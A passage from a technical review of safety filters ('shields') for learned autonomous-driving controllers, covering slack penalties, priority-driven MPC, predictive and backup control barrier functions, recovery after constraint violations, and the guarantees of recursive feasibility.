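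Xiong and colleagues use quadratic penalties with a weight of $10^4$ for all 12 of their slack variables. Eight of these soften limits on tyre forces, which are in newtons in their formula. The other four soften limits on how fast the car may approach the edge of its stable handling range, and these limits are scaled to 1. Unless their software rescales the forces, exceeding a tyre limit by one newton incurs the same penalty as exceeding a handling limit by a full unit, so the tyre limits are nearly hard and the handling limits much softer, despite the identical weights. They state that the softened filter no longer guarantees that the car stays within the handling range.

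Even if a larger weight is safer, an enormous one can cause numerical problems because solvers work with limited precision. With a linear weight of $10^{12}$, an error of $10^{-8}$ in the slack changes the objective by 10,000. The term that keeps the car's acceleration close to the policy's choice is only 9 in the example, so it can be lost to rounding error, and the shield may brake harder than it needs to. GEMSEO's *Exterior Penalty*, a documentation page for an optimisation library, describes the same difficulty for penalties that approach the constraint from outside, where larger weights bring the solution closer to the true one but make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small numerical errors have large effects. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* also gives an example in which a large linear term is harmful.

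In the car-following example with slack in metres, the required weight is 140, so a few hundred would be ample and $10^{12}$ is about seven billion times too large. It makes more sense to scale the constraints to similar units, estimate the largest multiplier and set the weight moderately above it.

### When the policy can outweigh the penalty

These thresholds assume a fixed weight on the other term in the objective. If a factor $w$ multiplies $(a - a_{\text{nom}})^2$, the multipliers grow by the same factor, and the linear weight has to rise from 6 to $6w$. A slack weight of 100 is more than enough at $w = 1$, but at $w = 20$ the threshold is 120, so the shield brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2.

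Hartmann and Naghizadeh ran into this problem because their network outputs the planner's weights as well as its targets. Their first version used a fixed linear penalty of 100 per unit of slack. During training, the network learned weights that added up to about 825 at each planned time step. These outweighed the slack penalty, so nominally strict constraints became soft. The large weights also slowed the solver. The network was trained to imitate another policy, so larger weights presumably helped it follow that policy where the constraints would have prevented it.

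They solved this by making the network's weights always add up to one and setting the slack penalty to one as well. The network can then shift emphasis between, say, speed and lane position, but it cannot make everything more important relative to the constraints. A further factor lets it emphasise some planned time steps over others, but this factor also multiplies the slack penalty, so the ratio of total weight to penalty stays the same.

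They compared the versions by the sum of the collision and off-road rates in 250 validation scenes in CARLA.

| Version | Collision rate plus off-road rate |
|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.045 |
| Constraints, unrestricted weights | 0.110 |
| Constraints, each weight capped | 0.326 |
| Constraints, weights with a fixed sum | 0.158 |
| Constraints, fixed sum and time-step factor | 0.050 |

Making the constraints nearly hard did not alone make the car safer. The version with a fixed sum failed more often than the one whose network could outweigh the slack penalty. Hartmann and Naghizadeh explain that the policy being imitated sometimes drove across a road-boundary line, where the constrained car could not follow, and that the car left the road more often as training went on. Each row is a single training run, so the differences between the versions are uncertain, but a high penalty does enforce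 a badly drawn constraint as firmly as a good one. The final version did help on unfamiliar roads. In scenes from Waymo's dataset, which neither policy had trained on, the larger constrained policy averaged a combined rate of 0.046 over nine runs, compared with 0.059 for the policy it imitated.

### Which constraint gives way first

When two constraints conflict, the penalties also determine which one the shield relaxes. In the example of the car between two vehicles, the constraint for the vehicle ahead requires an acceleration of at most −2 m/s², and the constraint for the vehicle behind requires at least −1 m/s². Any acceleration from −2 to −1 m/s² needs a total slack of 1 m/s². With equal linear weights, the penalty is the same throughout that range, so the solver picks the value closest to the policy's action. Because that action is to speed up, the solver returns −1 m/s², which relaxes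 only the constraint for the vehicle ahead. Equal quadratic weights split the slack between the two constraints and give about −1.5 m/s².

Neither result reflects a judgement about which collision would be worse. The front constraint stays intact only if its linear weight exceeds the rear one by at least 6. A comfort limit also requires a gap between weights. If, for example, passengers should not experience more than 3 m/s² of braking, the car brakes fully after the cut-in only if the clearance weight exceeds the comfort weight by at least 14. Each additional level of importance needs another such gap, and the required gaps depend on the situation.

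Prignoli, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications*, argue that choosing weights becomes impractical as the number of slack variables grows, and that engineers usually set them by trial and error. Their controller instead follows an explicit order of priority. The designer lists the combinations of constraints that the controller may relax, starting with the least important, such as comfort limits. Collision avoidance and lane keeping remain hard constraints.

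The method replaces the penalty weight with two steps. The controller first finds the smallest relaxation that makes the problem feasible, ignoring how well the car follows its planned path. It then relaxes the constraints by that amount and looks for the best motion within the new limits. The controller therefore never relaxes the constraints beyond this minimum to get a smoother or faster drive.

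The first calculation takes too long to run while driving, so Prignoli and colleagues train neural networks to approximate it. For each combination of constraints, one network predicts whether relaxing it would make the problem feasible, and another predicts how much relaxation is needed. The controller relaxes the lowest-priority combination that the first network predicts would make the problem feasible. The amount of relaxation is the second network's prediction plus that network's maximum error.

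They prove that the controller remains safe when other vehicles come closer than predicted, provided that both the prediction error and the networks' errors stay within certain bounds. "Safe" here means that the relaxed constraints hold, and the designer sets the largest relaxation allowed. They also tested the controller in simulated motorway scenarios based on real data, with unexpected disturbances, and report that it consistently satisfied the safety constraints.

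The bound matters in the cut-in example. The barrier condition requires 10 m/s² of braking, but relaxing the comfort limit completely makes only 6 m/s² available, so a controller with a hard clearance constraint still has no solution. If the condition required only 5 m/s², relaxing the comfort limit from 3 to 5 would be enough. When there is no solution, the algorithm of Prignoli and colleagues reports failure and stops. A car on a motorway can't do that, so it needs either a fallback or slack on the clearance constraint as a last resort.

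A strict order of importance can also discard too many objectives. Lexicographic MPC, an earlier method, solves one optimisation after another, starting with the most important. Prignoli and colleagues criticise it because, if it cannot meet an important hard objective, it drops all the less important ones, even those the car could have met without conflict.

### Slack that depends on uncertainty

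So far, the penalty weight has not depended on whether the shield's model is reliable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) scale the slack by the uncertainty of a learned safety margin. They train several neural networks to predict whether a robot will stay upright over the next several steps, and use the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

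Their shield has only one constraint, so it can compute the corrected action from a formula instead of running a solver. A formula of this kind is easy to derive for a quadratic penalty. If the nominal action violates the constraint $g^\top u + c \ge 0$ by an amount $e$, the softened solution is

$$u = u_{\text{nom}} + \frac{e}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + 1/\rho}\, g.$$

In ordinary following, $e = 3$ and $g = -1$. A weight of $\rho = 10$ gives a correction of −2.73 m/s² and leaves the slack of 0.27 calculated earlier. A smaller $\rho$ gives a weaker correction, so a shield could adjust the strength of its correction at every step by making $\rho$ depend on the uncertainty.

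Whether uncertainty should loosen a constraint is debatable. A learned margin may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and enforcing it strictly could make a good action worse, but the policy is also most likely to be wrong in those situations. Cheng and colleagues instead tighten the constraint by subtracting a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the predicted margin, so the shield intervenes earlier when the car's response is less certain. This seems the better default for a driving shield that calculates clearance from measured distances and speeds, because only the prediction is in doubt, not the constraint itself.

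Ju and colleagues tested their method on simulated four-legged robots, with random disturbances and uneven ground. It led to fewer catastrophic failures than either the same learning algorithm without a shield or an earlier learned barrier. The tests involved no other road users, so the results do not show how the method would balance braking too little against braking too hard in traffic.

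## What happens after a constraint has been relaxed?

With slack variables, the solver returns an action even when no action satisfies every constraint. The size of the slack is a poor predictor of whether the car will stay safe over the next few seconds.

### A broken constraint, a lost guarantee and a collision

In the cut-in example, a car travelling at 12 m/s pulls in 30 metres ahead of the shielded car, which is doing 25 m/s. The shield has to relax the barrier condition and, with a large enough penalty weight, brakes fully at 6 m/s².

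If the other car holds its speed, the shielded car closes about 14 of the 30 metres before the speeds match, and there is no collision. If the other car also brakes at 6 m/s² right after pulling in, it stops in 12 metres. The shielded car needs 52 metres to stop, so it would need a gap of about 40 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 30 metres, it hits the stationary car 2.3 seconds after the cut-in, at 11 m/s (40 km/h). The shield's first calculation gives the same slack and the same full braking in both cases.

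A constraint is broken when its margin is negative, which here means the gap is shorter than the headway rule requires. A guarantee is lost when the car no longer has a manoeuvre that is certain to keep it safe. In this example, that means it could not stop in time if the other car braked fully. Neither event is a collision, and the two can happen at different times. The table assumes that the other car holds 12 m/s and that the shielded car brakes fully until their speeds match.

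| Event | Time after the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Barrier condition needs slack | 0 to 1.4 s |
| Car could not stop if the other car braked fully | 0 to 0.9 s |
| Gap is shorter than the headway rule requires | 0.6 to 2.0 s |
| Collision | never |

For the first 0.6 seconds, the gap satisfies the headway rule, but braking could not prevent a collision if the other car stopped. After 0.9 seconds, the gap is too short for the rule, but the car could stop behind the other one.

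Xu and colleagues tested run-time filters and counted lost guarantees separately from collisions. Two of the filters predicted a braking manoeuvre but divided the permitted loss of margin between neighbouring vehicles in a way that did not fully protect the gap. One lost the guarantee in 14 of 60 one-minute runs and the other in 4 of 60. In the worst case, the predicted manoeuvre fell 1.21 metres short of the required clearance. None of these runs ended in a collision, because the vehicles never had to carry out the manoeuvre that would have failed. With the filters that looked only one step ahead, every collision followed a step at which the hard-constrained problem had no solution. A lost guarantee is therefore a serious warning, but counting it as a crash would overstate the danger.

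### Solving again at the next step

The simplest response is to apply the action that violates the constraint least, measure the new state and solve the same problem again. The speed check in Hegde and Bouroche's Hybrid Safety Shield has no other recovery mode. For steering, the shield cancels the lane change. Their experiments did not test recovery, because the shielded cars never broke the headway limit.

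The barrier condition helps the car recover. When the margin $h$ is negative, the condition $h_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)h_k$ requires the shortfall to shrink by at least the fraction $\lambda$ in every step. In the cut-in, the brakes can satisfy this condition again after 1.4 seconds, when the gap is 1.3 metres too short. If the policy keeps outputting +1 m/s², the shield allows the slowest return that the condition permits, and in theory the shortfall never reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap is still half a metre too short one second later and 10 centimetres too short 2.5 seconds later.

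Some shields relax the decay rate instead of adding slack to the condition. At a decay rate of zero, the shortfall does not have to shrink, so a car that is a metre too close could stay a metre too close indefinitely. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that this relaxation does not ensure a return to the safe set, and adds a constraint that keeps the decay rate above a chosen minimum. This forces a negative margin back up whenever the filter has a solution. With a minimum of 0.1, the filter would have no solution in the cut-in from about 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, when the margin is negative and even full braking can't raise it fast enough.

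### Predictive control barrier functions

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, prove that an MPC shield returns the system to safety. They begin with a simple softened version that solves two problems at each step. The first ignores the policy and finds the smallest total slack over the planned motion. The second keeps those slacks fixed and finds the plan whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposed. If a plan without slack exists, the first problem returns zero and the shield behaves exactly like one with hard constraints. The shield never adds slack to bring its action closer to the policy's, however much the two differ.

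This separation alone does not ensure that the car returns. Suppose the best available plan keeps the car in its lane for now but takes it half a metre over the line one second later. At the next step, the car could follow the rest of this plan, which still contains the half-metre violation, so the total slack has not fallen. The solver might also find a new plan with the same total slack that again puts the violation one second ahead, and nothing in the problem prevents it from doing this repeatedly.

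Wabersich and Zeilinger make two changes so that the total has to fall. If $c(x) \le 0$ means that state $x$ satisfies the constraints, their first problem is

$$V(x) = \min_{u,\,\xi}\; \alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lVert \xi_i \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x_i) \le -\Delta_i + \xi_i, \quad h_f(x_N) \le \xi_N,$$

together with the vehicle model and the limits on the controls. The $\xi_i$ are nonnegative slacks, one set for each predicted state.

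The first change is the term $\Delta_i$, which starts at zero and grows along the plan, so later states must satisfy stricter constraints. In the car example it grows by 0.004 per step. If the constraint is in metres, a state that needs 0.5 metres of slack when it is 20 steps ahead needs only 0.496 when it is 19 steps ahead. Continuing the old plan therefore reduces the total slack, and the new optimum is at least as good.

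The second change concerns the end of the plan, which should be in a small set of states where a known controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. A car that is far outside its limits may not reach that set within the horizon. The function $h_f$ measures how far outside the set the final state is. It is positive outside, the opposite of the sign convention for the safety margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger require $h_f$ to be a control barrier function, so some admissible control always brings the final state closer to the set. They also make its weight $\alpha_f$ large enough for this improvement to outweigh any slack that the extra planned step might add. In the car example, $\alpha_f$ is $10^5$.

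With both changes, the optimal value $V$ falls at every step until it reaches zero, at which point the car has a plan that needs no slack. $V$ is then a control barrier function, which gives the method its name. The stricter constraints also apply in normal driving, so the safe set is slightly smaller.

The proof assumes that the model is exact, that the solver finds the optimum and that nothing disturbs the car again on its way back. The car must also start where $V$ is below a certain limit. The return is asymptotic, meaning that the car approaches the safe set but isn't guaranteed to reach it by any particular time.

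The cars can still collide while the total violation is falling. A headway that is one metre short can still leave 15 metres of road between the cars, but if a constraint only keeps a clearance of 10 centimetres, a one-metre violation is a crash, and a proof that the margin will later become positive is of little use. The method is most useful for constraints that leave room for a violation without a collision, such as headways and lane limits beside a hard shoulder.

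Wabersich and Zeilinger's car example is a case of this sort. The simulated car drives at around 5 m/s, plans 2.5 seconds ahead and should stay within 2 metres of the centre line. The runs began at the extreme points of the region covered by the proof, and all returned to the safe set. There are no other vehicles in this example, but in the cut-in the other driver can brake at any moment, which is the kind of new disturbance that the proof excludes.

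Later work has weakened that assumption. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, show that under continuing disturbances the car still approaches the safe set, to within a distance that depends on the size of the disturbances. To reduce the computation needed to solve two planning problems at every step, they also train a function to approximate $V$, so the filter has to predict only one step ahead. The stability result covers errors in the approximation, and they tested this version on miniature race cars in simulation. For linear systems with convex constraints, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proves a similar return with a single quadratic program, provided that the safe set meets a robust invariance condition. None of these methods shortens the car's minimum braking distance,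 so if the other car stops within 12 metres, the shielded car still hits it.

### An emergency stop without a proof

A shield can also stop the car when the optimisation fails. Han and Miao (2020), in *Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an emergency stop when the quadratic program has no solution for any available manoeuvre. Their safety theorems assume that a solution exists, so the theorems do not cover the emergency stop.

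Stopping is a good response in the cut-in, where a well-tuned softened shield would also brake fully. It can be a bad one when there is traffic behind. Suppose a car is following 20 metres behind at the same 25 m/s, its driver takes one second to react, and both cars brake at 6 m/s². The follower hits the shielded car at a relative speed of 6 m/s, just before the shielded car comes to rest. If the conflict was between a comfort limit and a long headway, the stop would have caused a crash that a small violation would have avoided. Stopping halfway through a lane change would also leave the car across two lanes.

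An emergency stop is safe only if the shield has already checked that the car can stop without a collision from its current state. The shield has to make that check while it can still reject the action that would lead to the emergency.

### Searching with slack and checking without it

Xu and colleagues apply slack only to approximations of their safety conditions, never to the exact conditions. The exact conditions are too complicated for a quadratic program, so the solver uses linear approximations. Slack keeps the program solvable when these are too strict, and the solution is only a candidate for the shield.

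The shield then tests the candidate against the exact conditions, without slack. If the candidate fails, the shield adds new approximations of the violated conditions, calculated at the candidate, and solves again. It does this up to three times. If the last candidate also fails, the vehicle brakes fully while steering along the centre of its lane, a manoeuvre that the shield has already verified as safe.

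Even this check allows 0.4 millimetres for rounding errors. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an error of this size at every step could reduce the margin by up to 4 millimetres for a lane boundary and 8 millimetres for a pair of vehicles. Xu and colleagues therefore require clearances of 2 and 10 centimetres respectively, which are more than enough to cover these reductions.

In a comparison, the shield that searches for a candidate was much less abrupt than one that uses the same check and braking manoeuvre but brakes fully whenever the nominal action fails.

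| Shield | Full-braking fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Search, check and repair | 3.3 | 1.20 |
| Check only | 65.7 | 1.18 |

Neither shield had a collision or lost its guarantee. The search avoided about 95% of the fallbacks, although traffic flowed only slightly faster.

But this method protects the car only from bad candidates. Xu and colleagues assume that any new vehicle will leave the others able to stop in time. The cut-in breaks this assumption because the gap is 30 metres and the car needs 40. The braking manoeuvre would then fail the exact check too. Until the car regained its stopping distance, the shield could still apply the manoeuvre, but only as an emergency stop without a safety proof.

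### Slack as a warning signal

Slack can also build up gradually, for instance when a policy keeps following slightly too closely or a pedestrian's position is uncertain. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a monitor that switches to a more cautious filter when this happens.

The monitor tracks the residual, the amount by which an action exceeds what the barrier condition requires. A negative residual means the action needed slack. A step counts as bad if its residual is below a chosen threshold $\delta$, which can be positive so that the warning comes before any slack is needed. The monitor counts the bad steps among the last $W$ and allows up to $M$.

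The calculation behind the budget works like a savings account. Each good step adds at least $\delta$ to the margin's allowance, and a bad step withdraws at most the largest permitted slack, $\bar\nu$. If the car starts the window with a nonnegative margin, it also ends with one as long as

$$\bar\nu \le \frac{\mu^M\,(1-\mu^{W-M})}{1-\mu^M}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the fraction of the margin that must remain after one step. Chang and colleagues use $W=5$, $M=1$ and $\delta=1$, which gives a limit of 3.8. Four good steps pay for one bad step of almost four times the size, with a small deduction because the effect of earlier steps fades.

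The proof requires the slack to stay within the limit $\bar\nu$ at every step. The cautious filter's program includes this limit, but the ordinary relaxed filter's program, as printed, does not. Adding the limit there could again leave the program without a solution, because a sudden event can require more slack than the limit allows.

Two triggers for switching to the cautious filter were tested. The quality trigger switches as soon as the number of bad steps reaches the budget. The feasibility trigger switches only if the solver has also failed to find a solution. The cautious filter samples possible positions of the car and the pedestrians and limits the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. It is safer than the relaxed filter and keeps the car much farther from pedestrians, but it is slower to compute.

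The experiments consisted of 1,500 simulated runs with one to three pedestrians. Each method had 300 runs in the hardest setting, which had three pedestrians whose positions were uncertain by up to 5 metres in each direction. A run succeeded if the car always stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian.

| Filter | Success rate | Average closest distance | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed filter only | 67% | 6.3 m | 22.4 ms |
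| Cautious filter only, no slack | 98% | 11.3 m | 56.2 ms |
| Feasibility trigger | 94% | 7.1 m | 24.2 ms |
| Quality trigger | 96% | 8.3 m | 25.7 ms |

The distances and times are averages over successful runs only. Switching gave most of the safety of the cautious filter with far smaller detours. In a separate comparison of $\delta$ values, the cautious filter was active in about 1% of steps with the feasibility trigger and just under 3% with the quality trigger.

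The relaxed filter was a weak baseline, though, because it treated the noisy pedestrian positions as exact. Part of the improvement from 67% to about 95% must come simply from accounting for that uncertainty, and the experiment does not separate this from the benefit of the warning. The two triggers differ by only about six runs in 300, too few to establish which is better. The filtered controller was an MPC path follower, and a learned policy might produce different patterns of bad steps.

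Chang and colleagues describe the monitor as preventive. If the car is already outside the safe set and no available control can bring it back, switching filters doesn't help. In the cut-in, the warning comes within the same tenth of a second as the emergency, and the cautious filter can't brake any harder than the original one. The monitor is better suited to a gradual loss of margin, where switching a second earlier leaves the car with more options.

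### What to record

For each use of slack, the log should record its size in physical units, its duration, the constraint it relaxed and what happened afterwards. A count of the steps with slack would leave out most of what matters in these examples.

The effect of slack depends on both its size and its duration. In the cut-in, the first step needs 40 centimetres of slack, yet the margin only falls from 3 metres to 2.3. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a slack of just 5 centimetres can eventually leave the car half a metre short if it recurs at every step.

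The log entry for a relaxed constraint should include the constraint's margin and the applied control. Slack on a comfort limit may be what the designer intended, while the same amount on a clearance constraint may mean contact. If the shield relaxed the clearance while braking at 2 m/s², when 6 m/s² was available and no other constraint prevented harder braking, the penalty weight was too small. If the brakes were at their limit, the slack was unavoidable at that step and was caused by something earlier or by another driver.

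Chang and colleagues note that at 20 to 50 steps per second, solvers often report "infeasible" both when no solution exists and when they stopped too early to find one. If no solution exists, the system needs a better way of avoiding such situations, but if the solver stopped too early, it needs a faster computer or a simpler problem. Solving the logged problem again offline, without a time limit, would show which of the two happened.

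Recording has to continue after the slack returns to zero. In the cut-in, the slack reaches zero after 1.4 seconds, when the gap is still 1.3 metres too short. The log should show when the margin became nonnegative, when the car could again have stopped without hitting a braking car ahead, and whether there was a collision, including one from behind.

It is easy to credit a shield with too much without checking what happens after it intervenes. Han and Miao report between 4,416 and 242,976 "collisions avoided" per episode, depending on traffic density, but this figure counts the times their shield changed the policy's action. Many of the original actions might never have led to a collision, and the figure does not separate emergency stops from ordinary changes of manoeuvre. Replaying a sample of the logged situations in a simulator without the shield would give a better estimate of how many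 crashes the shield prevented.

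## When can a shield promise that no collision will follow?

In the car-following example, the shield keeps a headway of one second plus 2 metres and lets the margin shrink by at most 10% per step. Suppose the car is again travelling at 25 m/s and the vehicle 50 metres ahead is stationary. The margin is $50 - 25 - 2 = 23$ metres, and the limit on acceleration is $-25 + 23 = -2$ m/s². The brakes can produce 6 m/s², so the problem is feasible and the shield brakes gently. But even at full braking, the car needs 52 metres to stop, so it will hit the stationary vehicle unless it can steer into a free lane.

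If the policy keeps outputting +1 m/s², the barrier condition requires braking of 4.1 m/s² at the next step, 5.8 m/s² at the second and 7 m/s² at the third, where the solver finds no solution. A slack variable would then produce full braking, but the car would still hit the vehicle at about 7 m/s, compared with 5 m/s if it had braked fully from the start.

The collision became unavoidable earlier, when the headway rule allowed the policy's acceleration of 1 m/s² at 53 metres. At that distance the car could still have stopped with 0.9 metres to spare. A tenth of a second later it was 50.5 metres away, travelling at 25.1 m/s, and needed 52.5 metres to stop.

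The rule lacks recursive feasibility, the property that a feasible step now ensures a feasible step at every later time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the barrier condition letting the margin shrink by a fixed fraction per step at any speed, while the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The flaw can stay hidden in slow traffic because the required headway is longer than the stopping distance below about 49 km/h. A car that still has some margin can then avoid a stationary vehicle by braking fully, even if the barrier condition has no solution.

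If the car at 50 metres cannot steer clear either, it is in an inevitable collision state, a term that *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) credits to Fraichard and Asama. A margin can be positive in such a state. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) distinguishes a constraint function, whose sign shows only whether the constraint holds now, from a valid control barrier function (CBF). With a valid CBF, the brakes and steering can satisfy the barrier condition at every state in the set. The headway margin is not a valid CBF, because a car with no margin left can satisfy the condition only if it is closing at 6 m/s or less.

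### Keeping an escape available

The shield can avoid this problem by accepting an action only if the car would still have a safe backup manoeuvre afterwards. With full braking as the backup, the shield rejects the policy's acceleration at 53 metres, because one step later the car could no longer stop in time.

Requiring each plan to end in a safe set ensures that an MPC shield still has a feasible plan at the next step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why. After the car carries out the first control of a plan, the rest of the plan is still available, and the solver can add one more control at the end that keeps the car in the safe set. If the plan ends at a standstill, for example, the extra control is to stay there. The new problem therefore has a solution before the solver starts looking for a better one. This argument assumes an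 exact model and fixed constraints. Disturbances or a solver that stops too early need a separate analysis.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability would find every state from which the car can stay safe, but the grids it needs become too large for a detailed vehicle model. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore approximates this set of states from recorded driving data and uses it as a cost during training. The method improved emergency avoidance on slippery surfaces, both in simulation and with a real vehicle. However, the learned boundary of the safe set can be wrong, and a training cost does not prevent the policy from choosing an unsafe action.

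*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids computing the whole set by checking only the state that the car is about to enter. At each step, the shield simulates the policy's action, then the backup manoeuvre from the resulting state. If the backup reaches a state in which the system can remain safe indefinitely, without a violation on the way, the shield applies the policy's action. Otherwise it applies the backup for one step and repeats the check at the next. Bastani suggests that a car's backup manoeuvre could simply be to slam on the brakes.

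The safety proof has two cases, both of which assume that braking from the current state would avoid a collision. If the policy's action passes the shield's check, braking from the next state would also avoid a collision, because the check tests for this. If the action fails, the shield starts the braking manoeuvre already assumed to be safe, and continuing it will avoid a collision. In both cases the car can still brake safely at the next step, so the same argument applies again.

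The check takes time proportional to the number of simulated steps. If it takes too long, the shield can treat it as failed and brake, without weakening the proof. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the method as a version of the MPC shield that simulates a fixed manoeuvre instead of solving an optimisation problem.

Bastani tested it on a cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the pole stayed within its safe angle with or without the shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded one always was. Bastani also tried a shield without the backup manoeuvre that brings the system back to rest. It was safe too, but the cart hardly moved, because the shield could accept only states close to rest.

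When many robots share one shield, a single robot in difficulty can stop them all. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) therefore switches only the robots that need the backup, then checks whether their braking endangers any others and switches those too. The paper compares this method with a shield that switches every robot, using 500 simulated episodes for each combination of three or four robots with three or four obstacles. With four of each, the unshielded robots stayed safe less than half the time. Both shields prevented every violation, but robots reached their goals far more often with selective switching, about ten times as often in several cases. Groups of four robots with selective switching still reached their goals much less often than those without a shield.

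Full braking is not always a valid backup. If one side of the car is on ice and the other on dry road, braking each wheel as hard as its grip allows can spin the car. Gacsi and colleagues design a backup for this case that limits the car's rotation. In general, they require that a backup respect the limits of the actuators, have a set of states that satisfies the constraints, and keep the car in that set once it is there. They note that earlier work often relied on physical intuition and did not necessarily verify the last requirement. A standstill easily meets that requirement, since a stationary car with its brakes on stays where it is.

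### Moving the action only as far as needed

Model predictive shielding outputs only the policy's action or the backup. At 53 metres from the stationary vehicle, it replaces the policy's +1 m/s² with full braking. If the policy keeps outputting +1 m/s², full braking continues for 2.9 seconds, until the car is slow enough for one step of acceleration to be safe.

A backup CBF uses the backup to define the constraint, and a QP then finds the nearest action that satisfies it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) presents the method as a way to guarantee that the QP has a solution. The method normally requires a safe set for the car to reach after a fixed time. Its conditions are defined in continuous time, but software can enforce them only at selected instants. Gacsi and colleagues note that this may affect the guarantee.

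Xu and colleagues developed the Backup-Horizon CBF for vehicles that run in discrete steps. Its backup brakes every vehicle to a standstill while steering it along the centre of its route. The prediction continues until all the vehicles have stopped, so the method needs no separately constructed final set. From 50 km/h, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and ten steps per second, the prediction takes at most 26 steps.

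The backup value $B$ is the smallest margin that would occur during this manoeuvre:

$$B(x_k) = \min_{1 \le t \le N} h(\bar{x}_{k+t}),$$

where $\bar{x}_{k+t}$ is the state after $t$ steps of the backup and $N$ is the number of steps needed to stop. Each lane boundary and each pair of vehicles has its own backup value. The shield applies the barrier condition to this value instead of the present margin:

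$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k).$$

For the car approaching a stationary vehicle, $B$ is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 60 metres and 25 m/s, $B$ is 7.9 metres. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for one step would reduce it to 5 metres. A decay rate of $\lambda = 0.5$ allows this because it requires only 4 metres to remain. With $\lambda = 0.1$, 7.1 metres must remain, so the car has to brake at 4.1 m/s² or harder.

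The table gives the acceleration each shield applies at 25 m/s when the policy outputs +1 m/s². The calculation leaves out the small clearance a real system would add.

| Distance to the stationary vehicle | One-step headway rule | Model predictive shielding | Backup-Horizon CBF, λ = 0.5 | Backup-Horizon CBF, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² | −1.7 m/s² |
| 60 m | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² | −4.1 m/s² |
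| 53 m | +1 m/s² | −6 m/s² | −4.9 m/s² | −5.8 m/s² |

The row for 53 metres shows what a car would do if it arrived there at 25 m/s, although a car with $\lambda = 0.1$ would normally have slowed down well before then. At $\lambda = 1$, the condition is the same check that model predictive shielding uses, and the two methods differ only in how they handle an action that fails. The shield here applies the nearest acceptable action, which at 53 metres is a deceleration of 3.8 m/s². That uses up all the remaining distance, so only full braking would be acceptable at the next step. With a lower decay rate, braking starts earlier and is less abrupt.

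The optimisation stays small even though the prediction is long, because this shield optimises only the present acceleration and steering rate, and the backup determines all later controls. An MPC shield has to optimise every control in its plan.

### The proof, step by step

Xu and colleagues define a certified set of states in which every current margin and every backup value is nonnegative. In these states, the vehicles have the required clearances and would keep them if they all braked to a standstill. The proof shows that if the vehicles start in this set, the shield keeps them in it.

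1. Suppose the present state is in the certified set. If the shield applies the backup, the vehicles follow the braking manoeuvre it has already predicted. The smallest margin in the rest of that manoeuvre is at least $B(x_k)$, which is at least $(1-\lambda)B(x_k)$. The backup therefore satisfies the condition, and the problem has a solution.
2. The shield may choose a different action, but it must also satisfy the condition. The next backup value is then at least $(1-\lambda)B(x_k)$, which is nonnegative.
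3. The margins at the next step are nonnegative as well. In the vehicle model, the next position depends only on the present speed and steering angle, so the present action can't change it. The braking prediction already includes that position, and its margin is at least $B(x_k)$.
4. The next state is therefore in the certified set, and the argument starts again from step 1.

The proof also rules out conflicts between constraints, such as the earlier example with one vehicle ahead and another close behind, because in the certified set the backup satisfies the conditions for all vehicles and lane boundaries at once. The proof doesn't depend on the policy either. A badly trained network makes the shield intervene more often, but it can't lead to a state without a safe action.

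The search with slack described in the previous section doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof holds for any action that passes the exact check, even if it isn't the nearest safe one.

The proof covers only cars that are already in the certified set. At 50 metres from the stationary vehicle, the backup value is −2 metres and step 1 fails. Step 1 can also fail during driving if the shield receives new information. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for a robot moving among obstacles that it can't always see. Between map updates, the backup always satisfies the constraints. An update can abruptly change the predicted positions of hidden obstacles, which also changes the set of states from which the backup works. The theorem therefore includes an extra condition that must hold at every such change. Xu and colleagues' assumption about newly arriving vehicles serves the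 same purpose.

### How two cars share the allowed loss

So far only one car has been moving. If two cars approach each other, the distance between them depends on both cars' actions, and each shield has to choose an action without knowing what the other car will do. Suppose the smallest margin during their braking manoeuvres is 4 metres and $\lambda = 0.5$. Together the cars are allowed to use up 2 metres of that margin, but if each used 2 metres, they would use up all of it.

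An obvious solution is to let each car use half. Xu and colleagues instead give the larger share to the car that is approaching the other. Let $f_{ij}$ be the distance by which car $j$ lies ahead of car $i$, measured along the direction in which $i$ is heading, or zero if $j$ is behind. The share of car $i$ is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij} + \ell}{f_{ij} + f_{ji} + 2\ell},$$

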